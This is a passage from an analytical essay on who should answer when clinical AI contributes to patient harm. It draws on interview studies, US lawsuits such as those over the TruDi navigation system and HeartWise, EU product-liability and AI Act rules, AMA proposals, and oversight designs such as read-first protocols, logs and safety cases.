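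They also disagree about what a clinician has to understand. All four doctors wanted to know how a system reaches a particular result, though not in full technical detail. One AI expert thought clinicians really care about evidence that a tool works as promised. The comparison between opaque software and aspirin supports the expert. But one doctor complained that AI tools never perform in practice as marketed, so the evidence would have to come from the hospital's own patients.

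Nine people in one Finnish city cannot represent either profession. Five of them replied by email, and the live interviews had no follow-up questions, so nobody pressed the experts on what they would owe a patient if responsibility shifted back to them. An older study of software developers, *This is Just a Prototype* (2020), gives some reason to doubt that they would think about it unprompted. Those developers felt responsible mainly for fixing bugs and meeting project goals. They had wider ethical concerns, but these did not affect how they worked, which is close to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call an active responsibility gap.

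### Why agreement settles so little

Researchers often assume, like the people they interview, that responsibility stays with the clinician. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 27 studies discussed accountability, and 13 of them kept responsibility with the clinician. Only some of those 13 gave a reason, usually that AI is not yet reliable or explainable enough. That is a good reason to have a person check the software's results. It does not follow that this person should answer for every error they miss, and if anything, an unreliable product is a reason to ask more of its maker.

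Strong and colleagues describe clinician responsibility as a default legal position that cannot prevent predictable failures by itself. Only six of the 140 studies in their review proposed measures such as recording when and how AI influenced a decision. Without such a record, an investigator would have trouble dividing responsibility between a doctor and a developer even if everyone agreed to share it.

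The interviewees may also be describing current rules rather than their preferences. The Finnish experts referred to regulation, and the Dutch cardiologist who objected to a straitjacket also doubted that the law would allow responsibility to move from the clinician to a test. Khullar's question about who *should* be liable is a better way to learn preferences, but people may still answer from the arrangements they know. Asking them to choose between specific alternatives, such as a fund that pays injured patients or a vendor that pays for errors its tests should have found, would reveal more about what they prefer.

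Many of the participants had little or no experience of medical AI, which is a further reason for caution. The Dutch patients and cardiologists were prospective users of ARGUS, and 12 of the 20 patients had no experience of home monitoring, decision support or medical AI. None of the German patients had encountered AI decision support in their own care, and they came from self-help groups, whose members tend to be unusually interested in their treatment. Even among the 498 physicians in *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025), three-fifths of them radiologists, only 32% used AI for medical purposes. A doctor who readily accepts responsibility for an imagined tool may feel differently after signing a report that a real one got wrong. Some of the evidence is also old, as the Dutch interviews ended in May 2021, well before language models became common in clinics.

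Even if experienced clinicians, patients and developers all agreed that the clinician should be responsible, this could still be unfair to her. Patients have a practical interest in having a person they can reach, and developers have a financial interest in not paying. Clinicians want to keep their authority over decisions, and some may accept the responsibility that comes with it because they see no alternative. Such acceptance may make them answerable, as Kiener argues, but it counts for less if they would have lost their jobs by refusing. If clinicians become liability sinks, it will be partly because they accepted the role.

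## What lawsuits, incident reports and liability rules show

Interviews show who people think should answer for an error, while court decisions and regulators' files record what happened to patients, doctors and companies after real injuries. There are few decisions so far, and it is seldom clear from the files who was at fault.

### Few rulings

*Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, examines court rulings on injuries involving AI. According to their policy brief, *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software. Because the 51 include decisions about other software and some from outside healthcare, far fewer concern clinical AI. Mello told Stanford's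 Scope blog that the courts' signals about AI are "pretty faint". Court decisions also leave out claims that the parties settled.

The medical cases fall into three groups. In the first, software managed drugs or equipment. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, for example, a confusing screen led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. In the second, a clinician consulted software about a patient's care. In the third, the software was part of a device, such as an infusion pump or surgical robot.

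Patients who sued developers often lost because they could not point to a specific flaw in the design. They have to show how and why the software was wrong, not just that it was, and this is hard with an opaque model. Mello and Guha also found that courts do not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so a ruling about a badly designed screen could affect a later case about a neural network.

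### What device reports leave out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices and collects reports of malfunctions and injuries. Reuters searched for reports about the 1,357 products on the FDA's list of devices that use AI, and found at least 1,401 from between 2021 and October 2025 (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, carried by Tuoi Tre News, 2026). At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming.

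Neither number is a count of injured patients. One incident can produce several reports, many reports lack detail, and the published versions omit trade secrets. The FDA warns that a report alone cannot establish blame. Some of the other 92% may also be related to AI, because a report that a monitor missed an irregular heartbeat may not mention the cause.

Someone must also suspect the device before they will report it. In the hypothetical brain-bleed case, the hospital would probably record the missed bleed as a reading error. Nobody would report the software unless someone checked whether it had flagged the scan. Incident reports may therefore include few of the errors to which both software and clinicians contribute.

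When someone reports a problem with a device, its maker usually has the best evidence of what went wrong. At least 16 reports said that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, though none mentioned an injury. Medtronic reviewed the episodes and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to how data appeared on the screen and some to "user confusion". It declined to explain each incident fully, and outsiders cannot check whether its conclusion is right.

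Recalls are stronger evidence of a fault in the product. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of the device's authorisation. That is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules, according to Reuters. But a recall does not show whether anyone was hurt or whose decision led to the fault.

### Two sinus operations in Texas

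The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. In roughly the three years before, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By November 2025 it had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people had reportedly been hurt. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. But these counts don't include the number of operations, and if surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would have hardly changed.

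Two patients who had strokes have sued. In June 2022 a surgeon in Fort Worth used TruDi while opening Erin Ralph's sinuses with a small balloon. Ralph alleges that the system misled him about where his instruments were and that damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, led to her stroke.

At first Ralph did not know whom to sue and was considering three explanations, according to the appeals court's opinion, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024). The surgeon might have used the device carelessly, the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation might have misread the signals or failed to pass them on, or the device might be defective, particularly because of its AI. She already had an affidavit from the surgeon and testimony from the monitoring company. Her lawyer said the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the artery, while the company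 had indicated everything seemed to be working properly.

Ralph therefore asked to question Acclarent before deciding whether to sue it. Her lawyer wanted to know who had checked that the software was not "making predictive guesses" about patients' anatomy. A trial judge allowed the questioning, but on 7 June 2024 the appeals court ordered the judge to reverse that decision. By Ralph's account, she then had two weeks left to sue the company. The appeals court held that she had not shown why the benefit of questioning Acclarent outweighed the burden on it. Acclarent had also offered an affidavit naming the supplier of the AI.

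Texas courts limit such questioning because it is unfair to demand evidence from someone before saying what they have done wrong. This sensibly protects defendants, but it is hard on a patient facing the problem of many hands. Ralph had to accuse the company before she could find out whether it was at fault, and she later sued it.

The same surgeon operated on the second patient, Donna Fernihough, in May 2023, and she also suffered a damaged carotid artery and a stroke. Her suit alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in TruDi as a marketing tool and accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. It also alleges that the surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reuters could not establish whether he had, because a court order protects the supporting documents.

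The public positions of those involved show how little a patient can learn from asking each of them in turn:

| Party | Position |
|---|---|
| Surgeon | Cannot comment because of patient privacy and the litigation |
| Monitoring company | Everything seemed to be working properly |
| Acclarent | Denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi |
| Johnson & Johnson, its former owner | Referred Reuters to the current owner |
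| Integra LifeSciences, its owner since 2024 | No credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to the injuries |

These answers could all be true. Surgeons sometimes damage arteries when no software is involved, and a report to the FDA may show only that TruDi was present during the operation.

The surgeon does not fit the concept of a moral crumple zone very well. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) cites a court filing from January 2025 that calls him a "nonparty" in Ralph's suit, so she was suing the companies, not him. One reason may be that Texas caps the pain and suffering damages a patient can win from a doctor. The surgeon also had more influence over the product than most users, since Acclarent paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees up to 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. Both suits were still under way in February 2026, and no court had ruled on whether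 the AI contributed to either stroke.

### A heart screening in Alabama

A case that reached the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (ruling on Justia), separated the parties further. Josh Sampson, 29, went to a clinic for heart screening in August 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. Two family doctors owned the clinic and licensed the screening program from HeartWise.

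A technician at the clinic measured Sampson's heart with ultrasound, and the clinic sent the measurements to HeartWise. The company's staff typed them into its software, which labelled each result normal or abnormal. One of the doctors reviewed the report, which listed the ultrasound measurements as normal. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner then told him that he was healthy. He died 17 days later of a different congenital heart condition. The doctor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died.

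His widow sued the company, the clinic and the doctors. The trial judge dismissed everything, and the Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that decision:

| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Dismissed | Can proceed |
| Clinic | Can proceed | Dismissed |
| The two doctors | Can proceed | She made no such claim |

Mello and Guha explain that the negligence claim against HeartWise failed because its licence left final decisions to the doctors and because Alabama law did not count the company as a healthcare provider. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, also reports that the licence protected the company, but does not mention that the court revived the fraud claim. The court did so despite the licence, finding substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on HeartWise's descriptions of its program. The company had stated in a brochure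 that the assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", but its lawyers told the court that the program was for screening, not diagnosis.

The court also did not decide whether the doctors were careless to rely on the report. Mello and Guha write that the case could go to trial on the allegation that the doctors should have questioned the software's result, but the court revived the negligence claim because the doctors had never asked the trial judge to dismiss it.

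The software applied screening protocols from a university researcher and may not have been AI. The case is still one of the closest precedents for the missed bleed, because in both cases software gave a reassuring result and a doctor did not find the disease.

### How US law would treat the missed bleed

To win a malpractice suit, the paralysed man would have to show that the radiologist owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of care, and that this caused his injury. The standard is roughly what other competent radiologists would have done. According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), US law holds physicians accountable for malpractice whether or not they used AI, and no federal statute makes them share responsibility with an AI system.

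Expert witnesses would therefore argue about whether a competent radiologist would have reported the blood. The man's lawyer could point out that trainees in Geneva found most of the bleeds that the software there missed. The radiologist's lawyer could reply that those trainees had not seen a wrong all-clear from the software. The man must also prove that the radiologist's mistake caused his paralysis. If the bleed would have paralysed him even with prompt treatment, the malpractice claim fails.

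If the hospital employs the radiologist, it has to pay for her negligence. Many US radiologists work for separate practices, and the hospital may not be automatically liable for their mistakes. A hospital can also be liable for its own conduct. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients alleged that they were harmed because a hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. The man could similarly argue that the reading quota was unsafe, because it allowed less time than radiologists at the remote-reading service typically spent on a normal, unflagged scan. The alert threshold would be easier to defend, because a lower one would have more than tripled the false alarms.

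The vendor is the hardest defendant to hold liable. US courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product, although according to Stanford's Scope blog this is changing, and there is case law treating autonomous driving software as one. If a court did treat this software as a product, in most states the man would have to show that the injury was foreseeable and that a reasonable, safer design existed. He would have an unusual advantage on the second point, because the vendor's previous version detected faint bleeds slightly better. That version is evidence of a safer design unless the update improved something more important. He could also argue that the vendor should have warned radiologists about the change.

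Federal law may block some of these claims under a rule called preemption. Ralph feared it would block hers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred state claims over a device that had passed the FDA's full approval process. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a device that the FDA had cleared because it resembled an older one. According to Tuoi Tre News, most AI devices reach the market by citing earlier devices, so the maker of a bleed detector cleared this way would probably not be protected from such claims.

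HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a law firm's outlook, says no clear framework has emerged for claims against AI developers. A patient's lawyer would probably start with the radiologist and the hospital, because the rules for claims against them are familiar.

### Contracts that move the cost

A court's division of liability may not determine who finally pays, because the hospital and the vendor can agree in advance to an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a court awards a plaintiff $4 million, $3 million from the hospital and $1 million from the vendor. If the hospital has promised to indemnify the vendor against all claims arising from clinical use, it must reimburse the vendor's $1 million and bear the full $4 million. The plaintiff receives the same amount, and the public may never learn that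 the vendor was reimbursed.

Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate a fairer division, in which the developer pays for errors in the software's output and the hospital pays for errors from poor deployment or misuse. This division would be difficult to apply to the missed bleed. A lower threshold would have caught about two of the three bleeds that the software misses in every 1,000 scans. The hospital could call all three misses errors in the output, while the vendor could answer that two of them came from the hospital's choice of threshold. To tell whether a lower threshold would have caught the man's bleed, someone would need the score that the software gave his scan.

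In 2024, Mello and Guha thought hospitals were in a strong position to bargain because many developers were competing for their business. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the mock-juror experiments, told AJMC in 2026 that he expected software companies to be better able to protect themselves from liability. A large hospital chain might negotiate good terms where a small clinic would have to accept the developer's contract.

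Some developers also use disclaimers. When Mello spoke to the Scope blog, OpenAI stated in its terms for ChatGPT that nobody should use it for medical decisions and that the company would not be liable for injuries. Courts have usually not enforced such disclaimers when a product injures someone, which is another reason it matters whether software counts as a product.

### New rules in the European Union

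The European Union has largely settled that question with its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under the 1985 rules. A substantial update could bring older software under the new directive, but the small change in the invented case probably would not.

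Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, patients there generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a suit against a private company. The state's courts can only interpret existing national law to match the directive as closely as possible.

An injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive also makes these things easier to prove:

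- A person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the person has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it.
- A manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if it came from an update under its control.

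Ralph would have benefited from such a disclosure rule, although she would still have had to file a claim first. In the brain-bleed case, the man could ask for any tests in which the vendor compared the old and new versions on faint bleeds. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because someone else contributed to the harm. The vendor would therefore have to pay the man in full despite the radiologist's mistake, then try to recover some of the money from the hospital. This largely spares the patient the problem of many hands, if he can prove a defect.

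That could be difficult, because one missed bleed does not make software defective when its published sensitivity is 90%. A product is also not defective merely because a better version exists, so the comparison that would help the man in an American court is not enough by itself. He would have to argue that hospitals and patients are entitled to expect that an update will not make the software worse at finding bleeds without anyone being told.

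The directive does not cover medical services, so national negligence law still applies to the radiologist and the hospital. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people sue careless users or suppliers of AI. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. As a result, a European patient may find it easier to sue the vendor than the hospital, whereas in the United States the hospital is usually easier to sue.

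| Party | United States | European Union, for software marketed after 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Liable if a competent radiologist would have reported the bleed | National negligence law, often with a similar test |
| Hospital | Pays for the radiologist if it employs her, and may be liable for the quota | National law |
| Vendor | Liable if the man can identify a design flaw or a missing warning | Liable without fault if the software was defective |

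### Paying without being to blame

Lawyers and philosophers can mean different things when they call the radiologist negligent. A court compares her reading with what a competent colleague would have done. It does not ask whether she could have noticed the blood at that moment. If Neil Levy is right that people cannot notice things at will, she may not be blameworthy, but she could still have fallen below the standard of care. The hospital would then have to pay even if its directors, the vendor and everyone else had behaved well.

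The European directive can lead to the same result without any negligence. Suppose the vendor tested its update carefully but missed a failure on scans from one common make of scanner, as a reasonable vendor could have. A court could find the software defective and order the vendor to pay, even though nobody at the company did anything wrong. The vendor has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict that defence. Matthias's argument concerns behaviour that nobody could foresee, so even this form of strict liability may not cover the cases that worried him most.

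Liability law can also leave the patient without compensation. If the software in this case is more reliable than radiologists at detecting faint bleeds and everyone takes proper care, the radiologist has met the standard of care. The software probably isn't defective either, since no one is entitled to expect a test that never fails. Under both systems, the man would then bear the cost of his own injury unless the state or an insurer helped him. The law can separate compensation from fault, as Danaher says, but neither system does so for every injury.

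Alabama allows only punitive damages for wrongful death, as the court notes in *Sampson*. A jury there cannot award a family compensation for their loss, so any award looks like a judgement of wrongdoing, even if the jurors mainly want to help the family.

### What the American Medical Association wants

The American Medical Association (AMA) has proposed a framework for clinical AI liability that would move more of the burden away from doctors. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the AMA published it on 29 October 2026. The AMA's press release called for "clear accountability to protect patients". *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to be responsible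 for preventing AI from harming patients when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. The framework also targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

The guiding principle is that whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm should be accountable. Legal economists have long defended a similar rule because it encourages the people who can avoid accidents at the lowest cost to do so. In the invented case, the vendor was best placed to test the update, the committee to set the threshold, the manager to change the quota, and the radiologist to examine the scan more closely. These are sensible duties, but when all four parties fail together, a court still has to decide how much each should pay.

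Bettelheim reports that in November the association went further, calling for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products they used as intended injure patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the association says that organisation should be responsible for the harmful errors that result.

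The last proposal is the easiest to defend. It applies the control condition to people who may have no real choice, like the Dutch cardiologist who objected to a "straitjacket". It would also give the hypothetical hospital a reason to ask for the vendor's test results before making its radiologists use the software.

The protection for doctors is more doubtful. It depends largely on what "as intended" means. If the vendor's instructions require a radiologist to check every scan independently, one who misses a bleed arguably did not use the product as intended and loses the protection. If the phrase means only that she used the right software on the right kind of scan, the rule might protect her even if she barely looked at the scan. Patients would also lose the defendant they can most easily identify, and the vendor would still be the hardest to sue. Mandatory insurance would help only if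 patients could win against the insured company.

Hospitals mostly agree with doctors that developers and vendors should monitor how their systems perform, partly because flaws in opaque systems are hard to find. Device makers are more resistant to new duties. Their trade group, AdvaMed, has urged the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. AdvaMed's argument is about regulation, but monitoring rules also affect disputes over who should pay, because the less a company has to monitor its product after sale, the less evidence an injured patient will be able to obtain from it.

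Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. If he is right, doctors may need less protection than the association thinks. But Hilbert was speaking about AI companies in general, and there is little sign in Mello and Guha's cases that injured patients were winning easily against software developers.

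### Insurance for an AI that renews prescriptions

AI agents make the question of liability more urgent because there may be no doctor's decision to judge. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and AI companies over who will control agents and be responsible for them. He says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that healthcare providers are still liable in most US states. Hospitals particularly worry that an agent might act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records.

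The company Doctronic is testing a different arrangement in Utah, where its AI helps renew prescriptions. It has obtained malpractice insurance, which Anderson sees as a sign that technology companies may begin to accept some of the liability, especially for partly autonomous systems. Anderson says Utah is also considering shared liability.

Insurance provides money to pay a successful claim, which makes the claim worth bringing, but it does not make Doctronic liable. An insurer also has a financial reason to ask how often the system renews a drug it should have stopped. But the insurer may keep the answer confidential, and a patient who wanted to know why the AI had renewed a dangerous drug would still need someone at Doctronic to explain it.

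Some doctors want to prevent the arrangement rather than insure it. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March called on the association to draft model laws declaring that AI will not replace physicians in prescribing or managing care. It was also meant to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling AI "providers" to hold independent licences. Such laws would keep a physician answerable for each prescription. But a physician who approved hundreds of renewals a day with little time to check them could easily become a liability sink.

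## Which forms of oversight keep accountability traceable

A physician who approves hundreds of prescription renewals a day leaves a signature on every one, but an investigator could learn little from those signatures about why one patient received a dangerous drug. To judge a form of oversight, it helps to imagine that a patient has already come to harm and ask whether an investigator could find out:

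- who made each decision that contributed to the harm;
- what those people knew, or should have known, at the time;
- whether they could have acted otherwise;
- who must now explain each decision, and to whom.

The questions about knowledge and about acting otherwise correspond to the knowledge and control conditions, and the last question concerns accountability. A hospital can pass this test even if nobody is to blame. In the version of the brain-bleed case where everyone takes proper care, a good investigation would establish that they did, and the committee could show the family the evidence. The hospital fails if an investigator can't tell carelessness from bad luck because nobody kept the evidence.

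### A clinician who signs everything

The simplest arrangement is for a clinician to check every output and sign for it. The family can then always find at least one licensed clinician with a professional duty to explain herself. Most of the clinicians and patients in the surveys and interviews wanted something like this. So does the American Medical Association, which in August 2026 published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society on the physician's role. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the association is adamant that humans must remain in the loop.

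Ben Green (2022) criticizes this kind of rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green compared 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people actually use algorithms. The research suggests that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies then do harm, because they make flawed tools look safe and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its oversight plan works. The public or its representatives would review both the justification and the evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

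A radiologist is better placed than many of the officials Green has in mind, because she is a specialist and has the scan in front of her. But the automation-bias experiments suggest that she will often miss what the software misses. Green's point about institutions also applies to hospitals almost unchanged. A hospital committee that can point to a signature on every report has less reason to ask whether the vendor tested its update.

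With sign-off alone, someone investigating the missed bleed would find roughly this:

| Step | Who decided | Record | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training scans | Someone at the developer | None outside the company | No one the family can name |
| Releasing the update | Someone at the vendor | Perhaps a version number | No one the family can name |
| Setting the alert threshold | The committee | Perhaps minutes of a meeting | The committee, but no particular member |
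| Setting the reading quota | The manager | The work schedule | The manager, if anyone thinks to ask |
| Leaving the scan unflagged | No person | None, unless the hospital kept the result | No one |
| Reading the scan | The radiologist | A signed report | The radiologist |

Only the radiologist's reading is tied to both a named person and a document that anyone would automatically consult. Even that document doesn't show how long she looked at the image or whether she had already seen the software's result. An inquiry that relies on the paperwork will lead to her, whoever was at fault, so she can become a moral crumple zone without anyone intending it.

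### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands its capabilities and knows that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects. (This differs from the "tracing" argument about the drunk driver, which looks for an earlier blameworthy choice.)

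The standard is useful because a hospital can apply it before anyone is hurt. One reason to buy a bleed detector is that faint bleeds can disable people. After the update, the software responded less well to that reason, so tracking got worse. The vendor's engineers understood the update but did not know how little time radiologists had, and the radiologist knew about the quota but not the update, so possibly no one met the tracing condition. If so, the hospital should not have been using the updated software in that way, even if it had not yet missed a bleed.

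The tracking condition is hard to apply when people's reasons conflict. Radiologists want fewer false alarms, while a patient with a headache wants the software to flag anything that might be blood, and no threshold can fully satisfy both. The weakness of the tracing condition is that one suitable person is enough to meet it. A hospital might send a radiologist on a course about the software and declare the condition met, even though she still could not change the threshold or the quota.

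Omeljančiuk and colleagues adapt the idea to medicine with five requirements: clinical judgement comes first, nobody forces clinicians to automate, people can trace and explain what the system does, patients know about its use, and clinicians keep their authority. The ban on forced automation would help a radiologist whose hospital told her to defer to every clear result. But the list mainly concerns the clinician's position, and the missed bleed depended at least as much on decisions she had no part in. Omeljančiuk and colleagues derive the requirements from ethical theory and have not tested whether harms are easier to trace in hospitals that meet them.

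### Recording a judgement before the software gives its own

A hospital could ask the radiologist to enter her finding before she sees the software's result. The system would store her entry, reveal the result and, if the two differed, prompt her to look again and record why she kept or changed her finding. An investigator could then tell her own mistake from one the software had encouraged. If she first reported blood and withdrew that finding after the software reported none, the software contributed to the error. If she had already missed the blood before seeing the software's result, the result did not cause her to miss it at first.

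Both parts of this design have some experimental support. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, and physicians who received prompts gave more accurate diagnoses in Liu and Wu's small trial. Neither experiment tested whether the records would help an investigator.

Reading first could also help patients. If a wrong all-clear reduces detection as much as the mammography experiment suggests, radiologists at the invented hospital would find about 1.2 more bleeds in every 1,000 scans.

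The prompt is a more mixed blessing. Suppose the hospital's radiologists find bleeds as well as the trainees in Geneva and never report blood that isn't there. They would disagree with the software about 32 times in 1,000 scans:

| Disagreement | Per 1,000 scans | What a second look could do |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags a normal scan | 29 | Lead to a false report of blood |
| Software misses a bleed that the radiologist finds | 2.7 | Lead her to withdraw a correct report |
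| Software flags a bleed that the radiologist misses | 0.6 | Lead her to find it |

For every missed bleed that the prompt could help a radiologist catch, there would be four or five correctly reported bleeds that it could lead her to withdraw. The hospital might therefore require a second radiologist to agree before anyone withdraws a reported bleed after an all-clear, but let a radiologist add a bleed on her own.

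No prompt appears when the clinician and the AI both miss the blood, which would happen in about one scan in 3,000 at these rates. Rosenbacke and colleagues, cited by Omeljančiuk and colleagues, call this problem "false confirmation", in which clinicians tend to accept an AI result uncritically when it agrees with their first impression. It affected an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinicians and the system were, and explaining the AI's reasoning did not meaningfully reduce the tendency. The share would be much lower in head scans because most of them are normal, but the man in the original case may have been among those affected. Having a colleague reread a random sample of scans that both called normal would catch a few of these errors and show how common they are.

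With triage software, the hospital would also have to hide the queue and give her one scan at a time, but she might still notice when a scan arrived unusually quickly.

### Logs, and the duties in the AI Act

A log can record what the software did and what the clinician did next. For the missed bleed, the useful entries are the model version, the input scan, the score, the threshold, the time the radiologist saw the result, and any override.

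Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, and the man's scan scored 52. The committee had set the threshold at 60 and rejected a more sensitive threshold of 45. The vendor has kept the previous version of its software, and when an investigator runs the scan through it, the score is 63. The software would therefore have flagged the scan if either the vendor had not updated it or the committee had chosen the lower threshold, so both decisions made a difference. The hospital and the vendor might still argue about how to divide the cost, but neither could still insist that only the other's decision mattered.

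Rerunning a case in this way works well for locked software if someone has kept the old version, but badly for a language model, which may give a different answer to the same question. The log would have to contain the exact wording of the request and the reply, and any documents the model used. Even then, the supplier might have withdrawn that version of the model by the time of the inquiry.

The European Union's AI Act will require manufacturers to build "high-risk" systems that record events automatically. These systems include AI in most medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Manufacturers must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Hospitals, which are "deployers" under the Act, must follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign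 oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. Manufacturers and hospitals must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

These duties don't apply yet. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, and from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses that the Act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients. A bleed detector that sorts scans for an emergency department could arguably belong in both groups. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly, so manufacturers may never face the duties in this form.

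Even in its current form, the Act leaves an investigator with some difficulties. It specifies the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, so it does not expressly require medical software to record the threshold or overrides. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. Erin Ralph, who had a stroke after sinus surgery in Texas, was still trying to work out whom to sue nearly two years after the operation. The Act's right to an explanation covers only the separately listed uses, so the paralysed man might not have it if the law treated the software simply as a medical device.

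The main objection to relying on logs is that they contain little about why people acted as they did. An investigator could learn that the threshold was 60 without learning whether anyone on the committee had considered faint bleeds. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "solutionism", the belief that a new technical or legal tool can close responsibility gaps by itself, even though many of their causes are psychological or organisational. Who holds the log also matters, because outsiders could not check Medtronic's review of its own heart monitors. A hospital should at least keep its own copy.

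### Responsibility maps and safety cases

Mapping who is responsible for what can identify some of the people who would otherwise go unnamed. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, first released in 2023, Zoe Porter and colleagues start with the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and note that each part can vary. The actor might be a person or an organisation, and the occurrence might be a decision, an omission or its consequence. "Responsible" can refer to a role, a causal contribution, legal liability or moral responsibility. The paper provides a notation for drawing these relations as a network, which can show that one person has several kinds of responsibility for the same event.

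In the invented case, the manager's role includes staffing, and his quota may have helped cause the missed bleed. He is probably not personally liable, and whether he is morally responsible depends on what he knew. A diagram with one line from the manager to the injury would hide those differences. Porter and colleagues illustrate their method with a fictitious collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. They do not test whether such a map helps investigators reach better conclusions.

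The map is most useful if the hospital draws it before the software goes live. It might name the person who must approve each update, the person who reviews the threshold every six months and the person who can switch the software off, along with their deputies. The hospital would probably find that nobody had the job of approving updates, and could then fill that role before the software was in use.

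The English NHS already has rules that require something similar. Its standard DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use it. Each requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the software is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Each also requires a hazard log and a named clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in managing risk. For a bleed detector, one hazard would be that the software does not flag a thin bleed and the radiologist then misses it. The officers at the vendor and the hospital would have to record what reduces that risk and why they accept the remaining risk. An update that made faint bleeds harder to detect should lead both officers to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable.

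People can write a safety case that merely confirms what they already believe. Even if it then fails to prevent an accident, it can help investigators find who should answer for it. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, largely because the people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe. Haddon-Cave also criticised ten people by name, which would have been much harder without records of who had prepared and accepted the work.

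Named officers can also become scapegoats. A clinical safety officer who can write a warning but not delay an update has the same problem as a radiologist who can sign a report but not change the quota. These officers need the power to suspend the software and the independence that Thompson wanted for his overseers.

### The missed bleed with better records

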